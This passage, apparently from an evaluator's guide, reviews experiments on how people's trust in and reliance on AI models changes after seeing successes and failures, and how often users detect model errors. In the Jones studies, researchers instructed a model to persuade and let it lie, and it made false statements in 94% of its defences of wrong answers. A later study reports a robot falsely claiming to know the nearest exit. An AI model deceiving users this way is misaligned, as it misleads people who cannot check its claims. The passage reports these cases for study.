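The unchanged reports are just as ambiguous, because a person may have ignored the feedback or changed her mind by too little to bother with the slider. A model in which people keep learning but report in coarse steps produced unchanged reports 67.2% of the time, against 66.7% in the sequences it was fitted to. Rounding could therefore explain the unchanged reports, though this result doesn't show that it did. The people who never moved a report in all 30 rounds ended a task with beliefs 29.5 points away from the assistant's true accuracy on average, compared with 21.1 points for everyone else, so being right already doesn't explain why they never moved.

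When outcomes were equally far from what people believed, successes were slightly less likely than failures to move a report, with odds about 12% lower. If 33 in 100 failures moved a report, about 30 in 100 such successes would. This is the opposite of ignoring bad news, but the evidence is weak. The researchers note that a ceiling could explain it, since people who already report a high belief have little room to go up. Also, a success and a failure are equally far from the same belief only when that belief is exactly 50%, so any other comparison is between different people, or the same person at different times, with different beliefs.

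The researchers also tested which of 13 simple rules best described each person's ten reports on a task. "Never update" fit best in 35.5% of cases, and a rule with separate learning rates for good and bad news fit best in 26.1%. But when the researchers simulated data using the second rule, the procedure identified that rule only 40% of the time, so ten reports are too few to tell what kind of learner someone is.

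An evaluator can avoid much of this problem by asking people what they believe only twice, once before they see the record and once after, because a whole record can justify a change too large to disappear when people round their answers.

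## Check whether users could tell that the model had failed

A failure that a user doesn't notice can raise her confidence in a model, because she counts it as a success. Suppose she expects a model to be right 90% of the time, with a prior strength of 10. She uses it 100 times, and it is wrong 30 times. If she learned of every error, the Beta-Binomial rule would lower her belief to 72%. But if she notices only 9 of the errors and counts the other 21 answers as right because nothing looked wrong with them, the same rule raises her belief to 91%.

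### Without feedback, the track record made no difference

Jones and colleagues' experiments come closest to isolating this effect. In the first three, an AI model built a track record over four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all, half or none of them. The 123 students in the first experiment learned the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth conversation was about a question the student had been unsure of, and the model always argued against the student's answer.

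The third experiment, which assigned feedback at random, was a harder test. Each student's final question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so any student the model persuaded gave up a correct answer.

| Final question | Feedback | Model right every time | Right half the time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
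| Student confident and right | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Student confident and right | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |

*Share of students the model persuaded on the final question, by its record in the first four conversations, from Jones and colleagues.*

With feedback, the model that had always been right persuaded more students than the one that had always been wrong, by 34 percentage points on the unsure questions and 46 on the confident ones. Without feedback, the gap on the unsure questions was one point. On the confident questions, the model that had always been wrong was ten points more persuasive, though that difference could be due to chance.

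This pattern also appeared without a conversation. About half of the students in the third experiment saw only a one-line hint that named an answer. With feedback, 25% followed the last hint after four good ones and 6% after four bad ones. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%.

The 61% of students who sided with a model they knew had been wrong four times out of four were not clearly reckless. A student who initially expected the model to be 80% accurate, with a prior strength of 10, should have lowered her estimate to 57% after four failures. She rated her own answer as about 60% likely to be right, so the two answers were about equally likely to be correct. Giving way is harder to defend on the confident questions, where students were 95% sure of their answers and 21% still gave way to a model with the same record. Random switching would account for about 3%, although the group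 was small enough that chance could explain the difference.

### Resisting an error is not the same as detecting it

The students without feedback could still recognize some of the model's errors. In the second experiment, they were on average 93% sure of their answers to the first four questions. When the model disagreed with them on those questions, they accepted its answer 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. So they rejected many of the false claims, but still trusted the two models equally on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor is unreliable.

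That caution was reasonable, because 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence across the experiments were wrong. Anyone who counted every disagreement as the model's failure would have blamed it for many of their own mistakes.

The researchers pooled the four experiments and estimate that, among people who were 90% sure of their answer, the model was about 17 points more persuasive when it argued for a true claim than for a false one. Among people who were 50% sure, the difference was only about one point. People mostly consult a model about things they are unsure of, which is where they are least likely to notice that it is wrong. Participants who said they had studied physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade, though those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade.

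Several features of these experiments limit how far the result generalizes. All the evidence on what happens without feedback comes from students at one American university, who earned nothing extra for being right. The model's record was only four answers long, and everything took place in one session. The researchers had also told the model to persuade and allowed it to lie, and it made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it had to defend a wrong answer. Users may catch more ordinary errors, since the model makes no such effort to defend them. However, the model sometimes gave up a false position when challenged, which revealed the error to the user. A model that repeats an error without having been told to defend it might not back down.

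### Ratings registered more than behaviour did

After the last conversation, the students rated the advisor on seven-point scales. In the second experiment, they rated the always-right model as making wrong statements less often (3.0) than the half-right and always-wrong models (4.0 each), although all three had persuaded them about equally. The students had noticed something about the errors, but not enough to tell a model that was wrong half the time from one that was always wrong. With feedback, the ratings differed for all three models, at 3.0, 4.6 and 5.6.

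Even with feedback, students' reliance on the model did not fall as far as their opinion of it. In the first experiment, students rated their likelihood of following the always-wrong model in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, although most of them had just taken its advice.

The students also couldn't tell why the model was wrong. For the always-wrong model, their average rating was 5.7 for how likely it was to have made errors and 5.9 for how likely it was that someone had instructed it to argue for a wrong answer. It matters which explanation is right, because an honest error on a physics question is weak evidence about the model's other work, whereas a model that misleads its user on purpose can't be relied on for anything the user is unable to verify. A model that guessed would get all four two-option questions wrong one time in 16, so four wrong answers suggested deliberate misleading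 but didn't prove it. The students also rated the two explanations separately, so they could reasonably give both a high rating. Asking them to choose between the explanations would be a better test.

### The rise and the fall were about equal

The fourth experiment is the best place to look for asymmetry because it had a usable starting point. Its participants were American adults recruited online, and all of them received feedback. Of the 263 who made decisions, 140 talked to an AI model and the rest talked to another participant playing the advisor. The advisor had been right either two or four times out of four.

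On the first question, 74% of the half-right group deferred to the model, and this figure is the better matched of the two baselines described earlier. On the final question, 90% of users deferred after the model had a perfect record, 16 points above that baseline, and 55% deferred after it had been right half the time, 19 points below.

These figures don't support the idea that people ignore a bad record once they know about it, but they also don't show that people respond more strongly to a bad record than to a good one. The model happened to be right more often on those first questions (63%) than on the final ones (49%), and people gave way more readily to true claims. Adjusting for that would lower the starting point by about two points, making the rise 18 and the fall 17. The starting point also comes from only about 40 people, so the difference between the fall and the rise has a standard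 error of roughly 16 points.

Measuring each record against what people expected may even reverse the order, so that the perfect record had the stronger effect per point. If people expected more than 75% accuracy, the half-right record was further from their expectations than the perfect one. If they expected 80%, the perfect record was 20 points better than expected and the half-right record 30 points worse, so reliance rose by 0.8 points for each point above expectations and fell by 0.63 for each point below. If they expected 70%, the figures are 0.53 and 0.95, and the half-right record had the stronger effect. The two effects are equal at an expectation of about 77%. Nearly three quarters of people dropped an answer they were about 90% sure of for an advisor with no record, which suggests that they expected high accuracy. So people most likely underweighted the bad record somewhat relative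 to the good one, but this depends on the accuracy they expected, which nobody measured.

A perfect record barely made human advisors more persuasive. They persuaded 50% of people on the first question, 51% after a perfect record and 45% after getting half their answers right. People noticed that the perfect human advisors were rarely wrong, rating their frequency of error at 2.8 against 2.4 for the perfect AI model, but rated them much less reliable (4.3 against 5.4). This is probably because the human advisors explained themselves badly. Even when defending the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with under 5% for the AI model. If so, feedback that an answer was right increases reliance less when the reasons given for it were poor. The reverse is a worry for AI models, because their reasons usually read well whether or not the answer is right.

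### Wrong answers can raise confidence

In everyday use, people often have no answer of their own to compare with the model's. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, so that the AI model they supplied would almost always be wrong.

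In the second experiment, people declined to answer 44% of the time without access to the model and 3% of the time when they could consult it. Across the three experiments that scored answers, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without the model to 9.2% with it when no money was at stake. In the one experiment that asked about confidence, average confidence rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale.

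The paper argues that this can't be sensible delegation because the advice was wrong, but the participants had no way to know that. Someone who believes a model is usually right has good reason to prefer its answer to leaving the question blank, and the experiments didn't test whether people decline to answer as rarely when the advice is good. The drop in correct answers is harder to excuse, because some people gave up answers they would otherwise have got right.

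Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each right answer and lost ten cents for each wrong one. When the researchers repeated this rule beside every question, people with access to the model asked for its advice on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, declined to answer 8% of the time instead of 2%, and got 16% right instead of 11%. The incentive made them more careful but gave them no information about which answers were wrong.

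*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) provides a less contrived case, because nobody had instructed the model to mislead or picked questions to trip it up. People saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence, with a short explanation of each. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model's own answer was right, and still did so 61% of the time when it was wrong.

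People who adopted a suggestion in those cases were still right 22% of the time, presumably because the second suggestion was sometimes correct, so just under half of all responses ended in a wrong answer taken from the model. Those who rejected the suggestions did only slightly better, at 29%. On hard questions, people may recognize that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer. The participants were not experts in the subjects, and experts might have caught more of the model's errors.

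### Feedback helps people catch later errors, but only some of them

Telling people that an earlier answer was wrong can make them more suspicious, but it doesn't show them whether the next answer is wrong. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, secretly varied whether an AI assistant gave right or wrong answers to reasoning problems, and found that consulting it raised people's confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. In their third experiment, with 450 people, half received a 20-cent bonus and were told immediately whether each answer was right. The rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

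This is a large improvement, but people still followed more than half of the faulty advice. The study combined the bonus with the feedback, so its results can't separate their effects. Money alone had small effects in the film experiments, which suggests that feedback produced much of the improvement, though the tasks were very different.

Users can sometimes get feedback by asking for it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which 477 people received false health information from a chatbot, including a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. Some had a button that checked the answer against evidence, and others saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Nearly half of those who could choose whether to check did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked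 a button. People who chose to click may have been suspicious already, so the button was probably not the only reason their trust fell. The icon's failure is easier to interpret, because a warning that appears on every answer doesn't help users tell which ones are wrong.

### Estimate the share of failures that users detect

Evaluations need to measure which errors people catch, even when people say they check. In a representative American survey of 1,503 people, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, found that most of the public knows AI makes mistakes and that many people report checking its output. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked their 180 participants a similar question before testing them, and 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details themselves.

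Each participant made three everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that could be installed within a week. Two of the assistant's three answers broke one of the stated requirements. Participants could find each error by comparing the answer with the brief they had, but nobody had warned them that there might be errors. They named only 30% to 38% of the errors, depending on the condition. Those who noticed an error agreed with the flawed answer 24% of the time, compared with 92% for those who didn't.

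An evaluator could build on this design as follows.

1. Collect real failures of the model on tasks like the users' own, and sort them by kind. Invent errors only for kinds that are too rare to collect.
2. Mix them with correct outputs at about the rate that users normally encounter. People who find an error in every second output will start hunting for more.
3. Have people work in the real product, with their usual time and tools, and don't mention errors. Ask them to accept, change or reject each output and to say why.
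4. Count a failure as detected only if the person names what is wrong. Someone who rejects an output because she dislikes its tone has not detected its false date.
5. At the end, reveal that some outputs contained errors and ask people to go back and find them.

The last step separates the errors people could have found from those they couldn't. If a group names 30% of the failures unprompted and 70% once they know to look, a prompt to check might raise the share they find by up to 40 percentage points, but they will need outside feedback to find the remaining 30%. It matters that the third step uses the real product, because small features of the interface change how closely people look. When the assistant in Zheng and colleagues' study asked clarifying questions before answering, people spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of the flawed ones.

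Measuring how often users notice failures takes many outputs when the model fails at a realistic rate. Estimating a detection rate near 30% to within five percentage points takes about 320 failures, and more if each person contributes several. If the model is wrong one time in 20, evaluators need about 6,400 outputs to get that many failures. Most evaluators will have to raise the error rate, and should then treat the result as an upper estimate of what users catch in ordinary work.

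The overall detection rate also depends on the mix of failures. In a pilot by Zheng and colleagues, 6 of 21 people caught a broken requirement, but only 1 of 21 caught a factual error, a statement that contradicted its source. The simple average of the two rates is 17%, but if 70% of a model's real failures are factual and 30% are broken requirements, the overall rate is 12%. With only 21 people, the true detection rate for factual errors could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to 24%, so a full study would need many more failures of that kind.

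Sometimes an evaluator has only a log of which outputs people accepted. A rough estimate is still possible. Let A be the share of right outputs that people accept, W the share of wrong ones, and k the share of errors that they accept despite having noticed them. If people accept unnoticed errors as readily as right answers, then the detection rate is

d = (A - W) / (A - k)

In the study by Xu and colleagues, people adopted 77% of the model's right suggestions (A) and 61% of its wrong ones (W). If they rejected every error they noticed (k = 0), they noticed 21% of the errors (d). If k is instead 24%, the figure from the smart-lock experiment, d rises to 30%. Both estimates of d are probably too high, because the questions that the model got right were also easier for people. Some of those who "adopted" a right suggestion would have given the same answer without it, which raises A for reasons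 unrelated to detection.

An evaluator who knows the detection rate can tell how much of a flat response is due to missed errors. The user at the start of this section was shown 30 failures and noticed nine. If she reports a belief of 91%, she has given full weight to the errors she noticed, and the whole gap between 91% and the warranted 72% comes from the errors she missed. She could close most of that gap if she knew her own detection rate, since nine noticed errors at a rate of 30% imply about 30 in total. If she reports 96%, she is also discounting errors she noticed, and better detection alone won't bring her belief down to 72%.

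## Compare how people respond to good and bad records once they see them

If people rely more on a model after a good record but ignore a bad one, then among those who know which of its answers were wrong, only those who saw a good record should differ in reliance from people who saw no record. A brief search found no experiment with this result. In the closest test, by Jones and colleagues, once people had feedback, reliance rose after a good record about as much as it fell after a bad one. Most other studies find that failures affect people more than successes do. But few of them include a group that saw no record or ask people what accuracy they expected, so a large reaction to failure could be either an overreaction or justified by the evidence.

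### Trust ratings fall further than they rise

In *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026), 50 licensed American pharmacists checked whether the pills in photographed bottles matched the prescriptions. Each pharmacist checked 300 bottles, 200 of them with help from an image-recognition model. The model is normally right 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only about 79% of the time. After each of the 200 bottles, the pharmacists learned whether the model had been right and rated their trust in it on a slider from 0 to 100.

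Pharmacists moved the slider 2.98 points on average after a correct call and 15.80 points after a wrong one, which the paper calls a negativity bias. But by the p/(1-p) rule, this ratio of about 5.3 is right for somebody who expects 84% accuracy. The ratio should have been 3.8 for a pharmacist who had learned the AI's true accuracy and 66 for one who expected the usual 98.5%. The researchers didn't ask the pharmacists what they expected, so the ratio can't show that the pharmacists gave failures too much weight.

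A lopsided ratio can also come from arithmetic. If a pharmacist's trust ends a run of 100 bottles about where it began, its total rise must roughly equal its total fall. With 79 correct calls and 21 wrong ones, the average fall must then be about 3.8 times the average rise, whatever her temperament.

The exact figure of 5.3 is uncertain. It compares the sizes of the changes and ignores their direction, so it counts an occasional fall after a correct call as a rise. Counting direction, trust rose by about 2 points after correct calls and fell by 10 to 18 after wrong ones, depending on the kind of error and when the advice appeared. The falls were therefore roughly six to nine times as large as the rises. But in the runs where the advice was visible from the start, those averages add up to a net fall of at least 70 points out of 100, which is hard to believe. The researchers excluded the most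 extreme changes, which may have removed more big recoveries than big drops.

The size of the changes in trust is better evidence of overreaction than their ratio. If we read the slider as a probability, a rise of 2.98 points after a success and a drop of 15.80 after a failure fit a person who expects 84% accuracy but bases that belief on the equivalent of about four answers. After 50 bottles, however, her belief should rest on more than 50 answers, so a failure should lower it by about 1.5 points and a success raise it by 0.3. The pharmacists' reactions did shrink with experience, but each error lowered trust by only about 0.4 points less than the one before, or 8 points less after 20 errors. They seem to have reacted too strongly to the latest answer, whether it was right or wrong.

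However, a trust rating isn't the same as an estimate of how likely the AI is to be right. In an earlier experiment with 30 pharmacists, *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2025) used an AI that was right 82% of the time and again found larger changes in trust after errors. Half of the pharmacists also saw a chart of how certain the AI was. On average, their trust fell after the AI correctly rejected a wrongly filled bottle, although simply counting right answers would have led them to raise their estimate of its accuracy. The trust ratings probably fell because the chart usually showed low certainty in those cases.

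Ratings also reflect how much harm an error could do and how annoying it is. In the 2025 experiment, trust fell further when the AI approved the wrong drug than when it rejected the right one, though each was a single error. In the 2026 experiment, trust fell by 18 points when the AI interrupted a pharmacist to dispute a bottle they had correctly accepted. It fell by 11 points when the AI silently agreed with a mistaken rejection, although that figure comes from only 22 cases.

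### People cut their use of bad advice and were slow to restore it

Behaviour also changed after failures. In *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) asked 89 people to estimate the proportions of blue and orange in a flickering display. Participants made a first estimate, saw a computer's recommendation, made a second estimate and then learned the true answer. The study measured reliance as the weight on advice, which is how far participants moved towards the recommendation, as a fraction of the distance between it and their first estimate. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it.

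The recommendations were accurate at first, then much worse, then accurate again.

| Phase | Average error of people's first estimate | Average error of the advice | Weight on advice | Average error of the second estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3.06 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 1.58 |
| Degraded | 2.91 | 5.00 | 0.32 | 2.75 |
| Accurate again | 2.75 | 0.75 | 0.46 | 1.79 |

*Errors are in percentage points of colour, from Love and colleagues.*

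The best weight to give the advice depends on the sizes of people's own errors and the computer's. If people's errors were unrelated to the computer's and roughly bell-shaped, people should have given the advice a weight of about 0.95 in the accurate phases and about 0.3 in the degraded one. They therefore gave bad advice close to the ideal weight and good advice far too little, which is the opposite of what the claim predicts. Simply copying the accurate advice would have halved their final error.

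When accuracy returned, people restored just over half of the weight they had taken away from the recommendations. They had improved with practice and needed the advice a little less, but this hardly changes the ideal weight. Their second estimates were also worse than in the first phase. Love and colleagues suggest a simpler reason for the slow recovery. A source that is always within 1.5 points of the truth can't give a recommendation that is eight points off, so one such miss is enough to show a trusting person that they were wrong about the source. But a bad source can give an accurate recommendation by luck, and about 15% of the recommendations in the degraded phase would have been within 1.5 points.

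This justifies only a short delay. A degraded source would produce three accurate recommendations in a row only about once in 300 tries, and the final phase lasted at least 25 trials. People who still held back after the first few trials either feared another run of bad advice, which would be reasonable, or distrusted the computer for longer than the evidence warranted. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, and it had no group that received accurate advice throughout.

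Most of the fall in weight came after people got feedback showing how wrong the advice was. On the trial with the first bad recommendation, they saw an implausible number but not yet the true answer, and they still gave the advice a weight of 0.50, compared with 0.59 on the trial before.

### A record's effect depends on what people expected of its source

*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) found that the asymmetry can reverse. In each of 50 rounds, its 200 participants watched an AI guess which colour of dot was more common and state its confidence, bet a cent on whether it was right, and then saw the result. The AI was right half of the time for everyone, but it was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others. The dots were evenly split, so the only way to win was to learn how the AI's stated confidence related to whether it was right.

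The researchers fitted a model in which each result changes a person's baseline trust by their surprise multiplied by a learning rate. Failure surprises someone who expects success more than success does, so equal learning rates would produce roughly the p/(1-p) ratio, and unequal rates measure a departure from it. People gave extra weight to the overconfident AI's failures, with a learning rate of 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. They gave extra weight to the underconfident AI's successes, with a rate of 0.51 after right answers and 0.14 after wrong ones.

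Li and Steyvers interpret this as people attending to the most informative errors. But the fitted rates may partly reflect the fact that people had to lower their baseline trust to do well with the overconfident AI and raise it to do well with the underconfident one. The model also included a second learning process, for how much a person heeds the stated confidence, and its rates were unequal in the opposite direction. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency either to overweight bad news or to ignore it.

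Some people in this experiment did come close to ignoring failures. A fourth AI was right more often when it reported low confidence, and 44% of the people who used it never learned to bet accordingly. After wrong answers, they updated their view of what the confidence score meant at a learning rate of 0.015, compared with 0.50 among those who learned. But they also learned more slowly from right answers (0.04 compared with 0.14), so they were failing to revise a mistaken assumption, not just overlooking bad news.

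In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) kept the record the same and changed only its supposed source. They told some people that the sequences of successes and failures were an AI model's stock-price predictions, others that they were a human forecaster's, and others that they came from rolls of dice. Each person saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes and, after each one, decided whether to count on the next outcome being a success. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed responses from 810.

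When people believed that an AI had made the predictions, they counted on the next one about 80% of the time after five or six successes in eight, and just over 20% of the time after two or three. The average difference in how often they did so after mostly good and mostly bad records was 56 percentage points for the AI, 61 for the human and 30 for the dice. Whether the AI's successes came early or late made almost no difference. These people didn't ignore bad records. The experiment didn't measure how many people would have counted on an AI with no record. If about half would have, good and bad records had equal effects, but if 70% would have, bad records had a much larger effect.

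A later stage of the experiment allows a rough comparison with people who had seen no AI or human record. Everyone chose whether an AI or a human would supply one last sequence. Of the people who had seen only dice, 82% chose the AI, compared with 57% of those who had just seen 24 sequences from AI models, in which exactly half of the outcomes were failures. Seeing a mediocre record therefore seems to have reduced the share choosing the AI by about 25 percentage points. The same record did not reduce the share choosing a human, which was 18% whether people had seen human forecasts or dice, but that share had little room to fall.

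This looks like algorithm aversion, but choosing a sequence to bet on is not the same as relying on a forecaster, because a person can also win by betting against a poor one. People had also just learned how well their own guesses had done. Those with AI sequences chose the AI again 65% of the time when the researchers had arranged for typical guesses to be right, and 47% when they had arranged for them to be wrong. Some people may have blamed the AI for their own score.

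People also start with different beliefs. Biswas and colleagues found that each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation was associated with an initial belief about eight percentage points higher. Two users who are two points apart might start at 73% and 90%. For the first user, a failure should count 2.7 times as much as a success, and for the second, nine times as much. Averaging their reactions and comparing the result with a single benchmark will misjudge at least one of them.

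### Expertise can help people use a record, but not always

People who know a subject might respond to a bad record by rejecting bad advice. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) tested 59 nurses and nine physicians on 21 short fictional cases. Each case came with an AI recommendation, and 11 of the 21 recommendations were deliberately wrong. The clinicians accepted or rejected each recommendation, rated their trust in it and then learned whether it was correct.

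The clinicians accepted half of the wrong recommendations. Only 41% accepted the first wrong one, which came after four correct ones, but an average of 51% accepted the ten later wrong ones. Their acceptance of wrong advice therefore didn't fall as more errors were revealed. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing people ignoring a bad record, but the later errors may have been harder to spot. The clinicians also accepted about five in six of the correct recommendations, so they were judging the cases rather than accepting everything. Two thirds of their decisions were right, compared with 48% of the AI's recommendations.

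The clinicians' trust ratings are inconclusive. Trust fell by about a point on a seven-point scale in one half of the sample, but it didn't fall at all in the other half, which had different cases and a 45-second limit. The clinicians also gave each rating before learning the answer, so a low rating could reflect earlier failures or an implausible recommendation.

Training in the task itself may make people more responsive. *Training and AI Aversion*, a seminar abstract from the Chinese University of Hong Kong's business school, describes an experiment that compared people trained in a prediction task with people who had only equivalent experience. The trained group was slightly more willing to use AI advice overall. They cut their use of it more after seeing the AI do badly, and increased it when the AI beat them. In follow-up studies, the drop after bad performance was larger than the rise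 after good performance, and it extended to irrelevant tasks. This is weak evidence, because the abstract gives no figures and the closely matching plan that Gao, Wang and Wang registered in 2021, *Expertise, Personal Experience and Algorithm Aversion*, reports no results. If the findings hold up, the spread to irrelevant tasks looks most like a mistake.

### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Measure | Did people learn which answers were wrong? | Direction |
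|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Trust rating | Yes, after each one | Larger change after failures |
| Kim and colleagues (2025) | Trust rating | Yes, after each one | Larger change after failures |
| Biswas and colleagues | Stated belief | Yes, after each one | Too little change overall |
| Herold and colleagues | Prediction of next outcome | Yes, as a full record | Strong response to both |
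| Li and Steyvers | Bet on whether the AI is right | Yes, after each one | Depends on the AI's stated confidence |
| Love and colleagues | Behaviour: weight on advice | Yes, after each one | Large fall, partial recovery |
| *Training and AI Aversion* | Behaviour: weight on advice | Yes | Larger fall among trained people |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Behaviour: choice of forecaster | Yes, as a full record | Less use after seeing a record |
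| Choudhury and colleagues | Behaviour and trust rating | Yes, after each one | Mixed |
| Jones and colleagues, with feedback | Behaviour: giving way to advice | Yes, after each one | Rise and fall about equal |
| Jones and colleagues, without feedback | Behaviour: giving way to advice | Only if they noticed | No clear response to either |

Seeing a model fail does reduce reliance among most people who can recognize its errors. In nearly every study that revealed the errors, a bad record lowered trust, belief or use, often by more than a good record raised it. This doesn't show that people overreact to failure, because most of these studies used models that were right more often than not, or that people probably expected to be, and a failure should then affect people more than a success. None of the studies measured both what people expected and how they responded to good and bad records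 separately well enough to establish a bias in either direction. The best guess is that people weigh failures against successes roughly as they should, with large exceptions that depend on the setting.

Much of the remaining conflict comes from the choice of measure. The pharmacists' trust ratings changed too much after every call, while the stated beliefs in the study by Biswas and colleagues changed only about half as much as they should have. The same person could show both patterns if she reacts to the last answer when rating her trust on a slider, but considers the whole record when asked about the next answer. An evaluator who relied on the slider might conclude that users are too sensitive to failure and try to reassure them, when their beliefs about accuracy are already changing too slowly.

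How people respond also depends on their alternatives. In the colour task, everyone could fall back on their own estimate, and in the experiments of Dietvorst and colleagues, people could bet on a human forecast instead, so moving away from the model was easy. The clinicians had to accept or reject each recommendation whole, and they couldn't tell from the AI's bad record which ones to reject. A bad record is easiest to act on when people can put less weight on every answer, as in the colour task, but much everyday work with AI models requires them to accept or reject each output as it comes.

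## Find out why a failure that was noticed left use unchanged

A user who notices a failure and keeps using the model as before may still trust it, or she may have lost trust in it but have another reason to use it. Her trust may survive because she blames her own prompt, treats the failure as an exception or as the fault of an old version, or learns less from bad outcomes than from good ones. If she has lost trust, she may carry on out of habit, because checking takes more effort than it seems worth, because she has no alternative, or because her employer expects it. More evidence of failure could change the mind of someone who still trusts the model, but it won't have much effect on someone who already distrusts it and has to use it anyway.

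Continuing to use the model as before can also be the right decision, for instance when little is at stake. An evaluator should therefore work out what change in use, if any, the failure justified before looking for any of these causes.

### People followed a robot that had just led them astray

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette and colleagues, 2016) describes an early and much-discussed experiment at Georgia Tech. Volunteers followed a robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. In the main comparison, the robot took an efficient route for 13 people, but for another 13 it went into the wrong room and circled twice before reaching the right one. Artificial smoke then filled the hallway they had come in by and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building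 instead of the marked doorway they had entered through, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). All 26 people followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it go into the wrong room.

This doesn't show that the failure had no effect. If only 80% of people would follow a robot after seeing it get lost, all 13 would still do so about one time in 18. The experiment also recorded whether or not each person followed the robot, and everyone in the comparison group did, so people's confidence could have dropped a long way without changing what they did. People may also have followed the robot because the obvious alternative was to walk into the smoke.

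The researchers tried other failures on 16 more volunteers. They told some that the robot had broken down, and had it point others towards a dark room with no visible exit. Even then, most people didn't leave the way they had come in, but each of these groups had only five or six members. The one thing that persuaded people not to follow the robot was an error during the emergency itself, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*

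Wagner, one of the researchers, notes in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that few participants noticed the exit sign, and that participants were focused on the robot and said they trusted it. The researchers suggested that participants followed the robot because it had become an authority figure. They also considered that people were being polite, knew they weren't in danger, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. *The Development of Overtrust* proposes instead that real danger makes people more willing to hand responsibility to a machine, but that fits poorly with the participants' low ratings of how realistic the emergency was. Habit can't explain their behavior, because they had met the robot only minutes before.

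In virtual versions of the experiment, failures did reduce people's use of the robot. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people had to escape from two computer-generated mazes under time pressure and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide them. When the robot performed poorly, self-reported trust dropped by 53%, and people who lost trust mostly stopped using it (the correlation between trust and use was 0.75). *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) reports that in a later virtual office, 75% of people followed a robot that had made no mistakes and 60% followed one that had.

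Wagner reports mixed results from the group's attempts to confirm its simulations with physical experiments. The pandemic postponed one planned in-person study, and by 2022 the group was building a virtual-reality version because convincing emergencies are hard to stage (*Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*, 2022). The finding that people ignore a robot's failure therefore rests mostly on 13 people in one building. It is better evidence that the setting can outweigh a robot's bad record than that people generally disregard such a record.

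### Blaming the prompt

A chatbot's answer depends partly on what the user typed, so she can blame a failure on her own wording. If she starts at 90% with a prior strength of 10, a failure should lower her belief to 82%. But if she assigns the model only a quarter of the blame, and so counts only a quarter of a failure, her belief will fall only to about 88%.

This is a mistake unless she has learned to write better prompts. She needs to know how often the model is right when she uses it, so if she will word the next request the same way, she should count the failure in full.

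The evidence that self-blame keeps people using AI models is thin, and some related evidence points the other way. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to judge whether statements were true with the help of an AI's probability estimates. People gave the AI too little weight, almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own information. But they had not written any prompts, so they had less to blame themselves for. A direct test would be to show everyone the same failure and tell a random half that a skilled user had written the prompt. If self-blame matters, that half should lose more confidence in the AI.

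### Treating the failure as an exception

A user may accept that the model was at fault and still think the failure is no guide to the next task, because the circumstances were odd or the developer has since fixed the problem. In the Georgia Tech experiment, people followed a robot that had got lost on the way to a meeting but became warier of one that made errors during the emergency. They may have thought the earlier detour was irrelevant to finding an exit.

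A brief claim of competence can be enough to make people disregard a failure. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) ran a virtual evacuation with about 60 people in each group. The robot first led everyone in a figure of eight around some office cubicles. During the emergency, it asked them to follow it while a crowd ran the other way. When it only asked them to follow, 22% did, compared with 44% when it added that it knew the closest exit. The added claim didn't mention the detour and was false, since both exits were equally far away.

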